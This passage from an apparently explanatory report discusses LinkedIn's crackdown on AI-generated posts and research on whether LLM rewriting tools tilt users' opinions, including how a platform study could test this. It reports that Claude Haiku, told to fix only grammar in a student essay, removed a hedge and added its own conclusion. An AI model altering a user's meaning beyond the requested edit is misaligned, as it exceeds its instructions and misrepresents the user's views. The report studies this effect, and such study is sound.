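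LinkedIn cited authenticity, not political bias, as its reason. WICPA's *LinkedIn cracks down on ‘AI slop’ with new reporting tool* (2026) quotes Srinivasan as writing that people come to LinkedIn to "share their real perspectives, ideas and expertise". The announcement came less than four weeks after the Oxford press release, but LinkedIn had been trying to discourage AI content since May.

LinkedIn also added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", or low-quality AI content. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that users clicked it more than a million times in the first two weeks. Srinivasan said that posts LinkedIn classed as slop were getting 40% fewer views from members than a few weeks earlier. If a platform's feeds were 41% AI text and views of all of it fell by 40%, the AI share would drop to about 29%. Reducing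 views of AI posts might limit the drift more than removing the AI rewrite button does, because it also affects posts that people write with ChatGPT and paste in.

A proofreader might still slightly change the opinions in posts. Jaques and colleagues gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. The expert's comments may have encouraged such changes, and LinkedIn's proofreader would presumably work without comments like these.

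### What a direct test would require

Tsirtsis and colleagues would like to have people judge the stance of the rewrites and to test whether an LLM's bias affects how often users accept its suggestions. Röttger and colleagues have done something close to both, but they used paragraphs of 100 words or more instead of tweets and measured extremity rather than a tilt towards one side. Their method would work on the Oxford study's tweets and rewrites at modest cost.

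Tsirtsis and colleagues also propose a large platform study, which would be much harder because it would have to measure the effect on a whole network. The researchers would have to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other, and survey their members over months. Giving the rewriting button to randomly chosen individuals wouldn't work well, because followers without the button would also read the edited posts.

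Such a study would need about 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1, the extra persuasion found in the experiment with 7,996 readers. This assumes that opinions on the topic have a standard deviation of 0.3. Randomising whole communities instead of individuals would raise the number considerably, since people in the same community influence each other.

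Only a platform could easily test this on real users, and LinkedIn no longer has the AI rewrite button. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved outside researchers access to data on systemic risks. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all the platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body to arrange such access.
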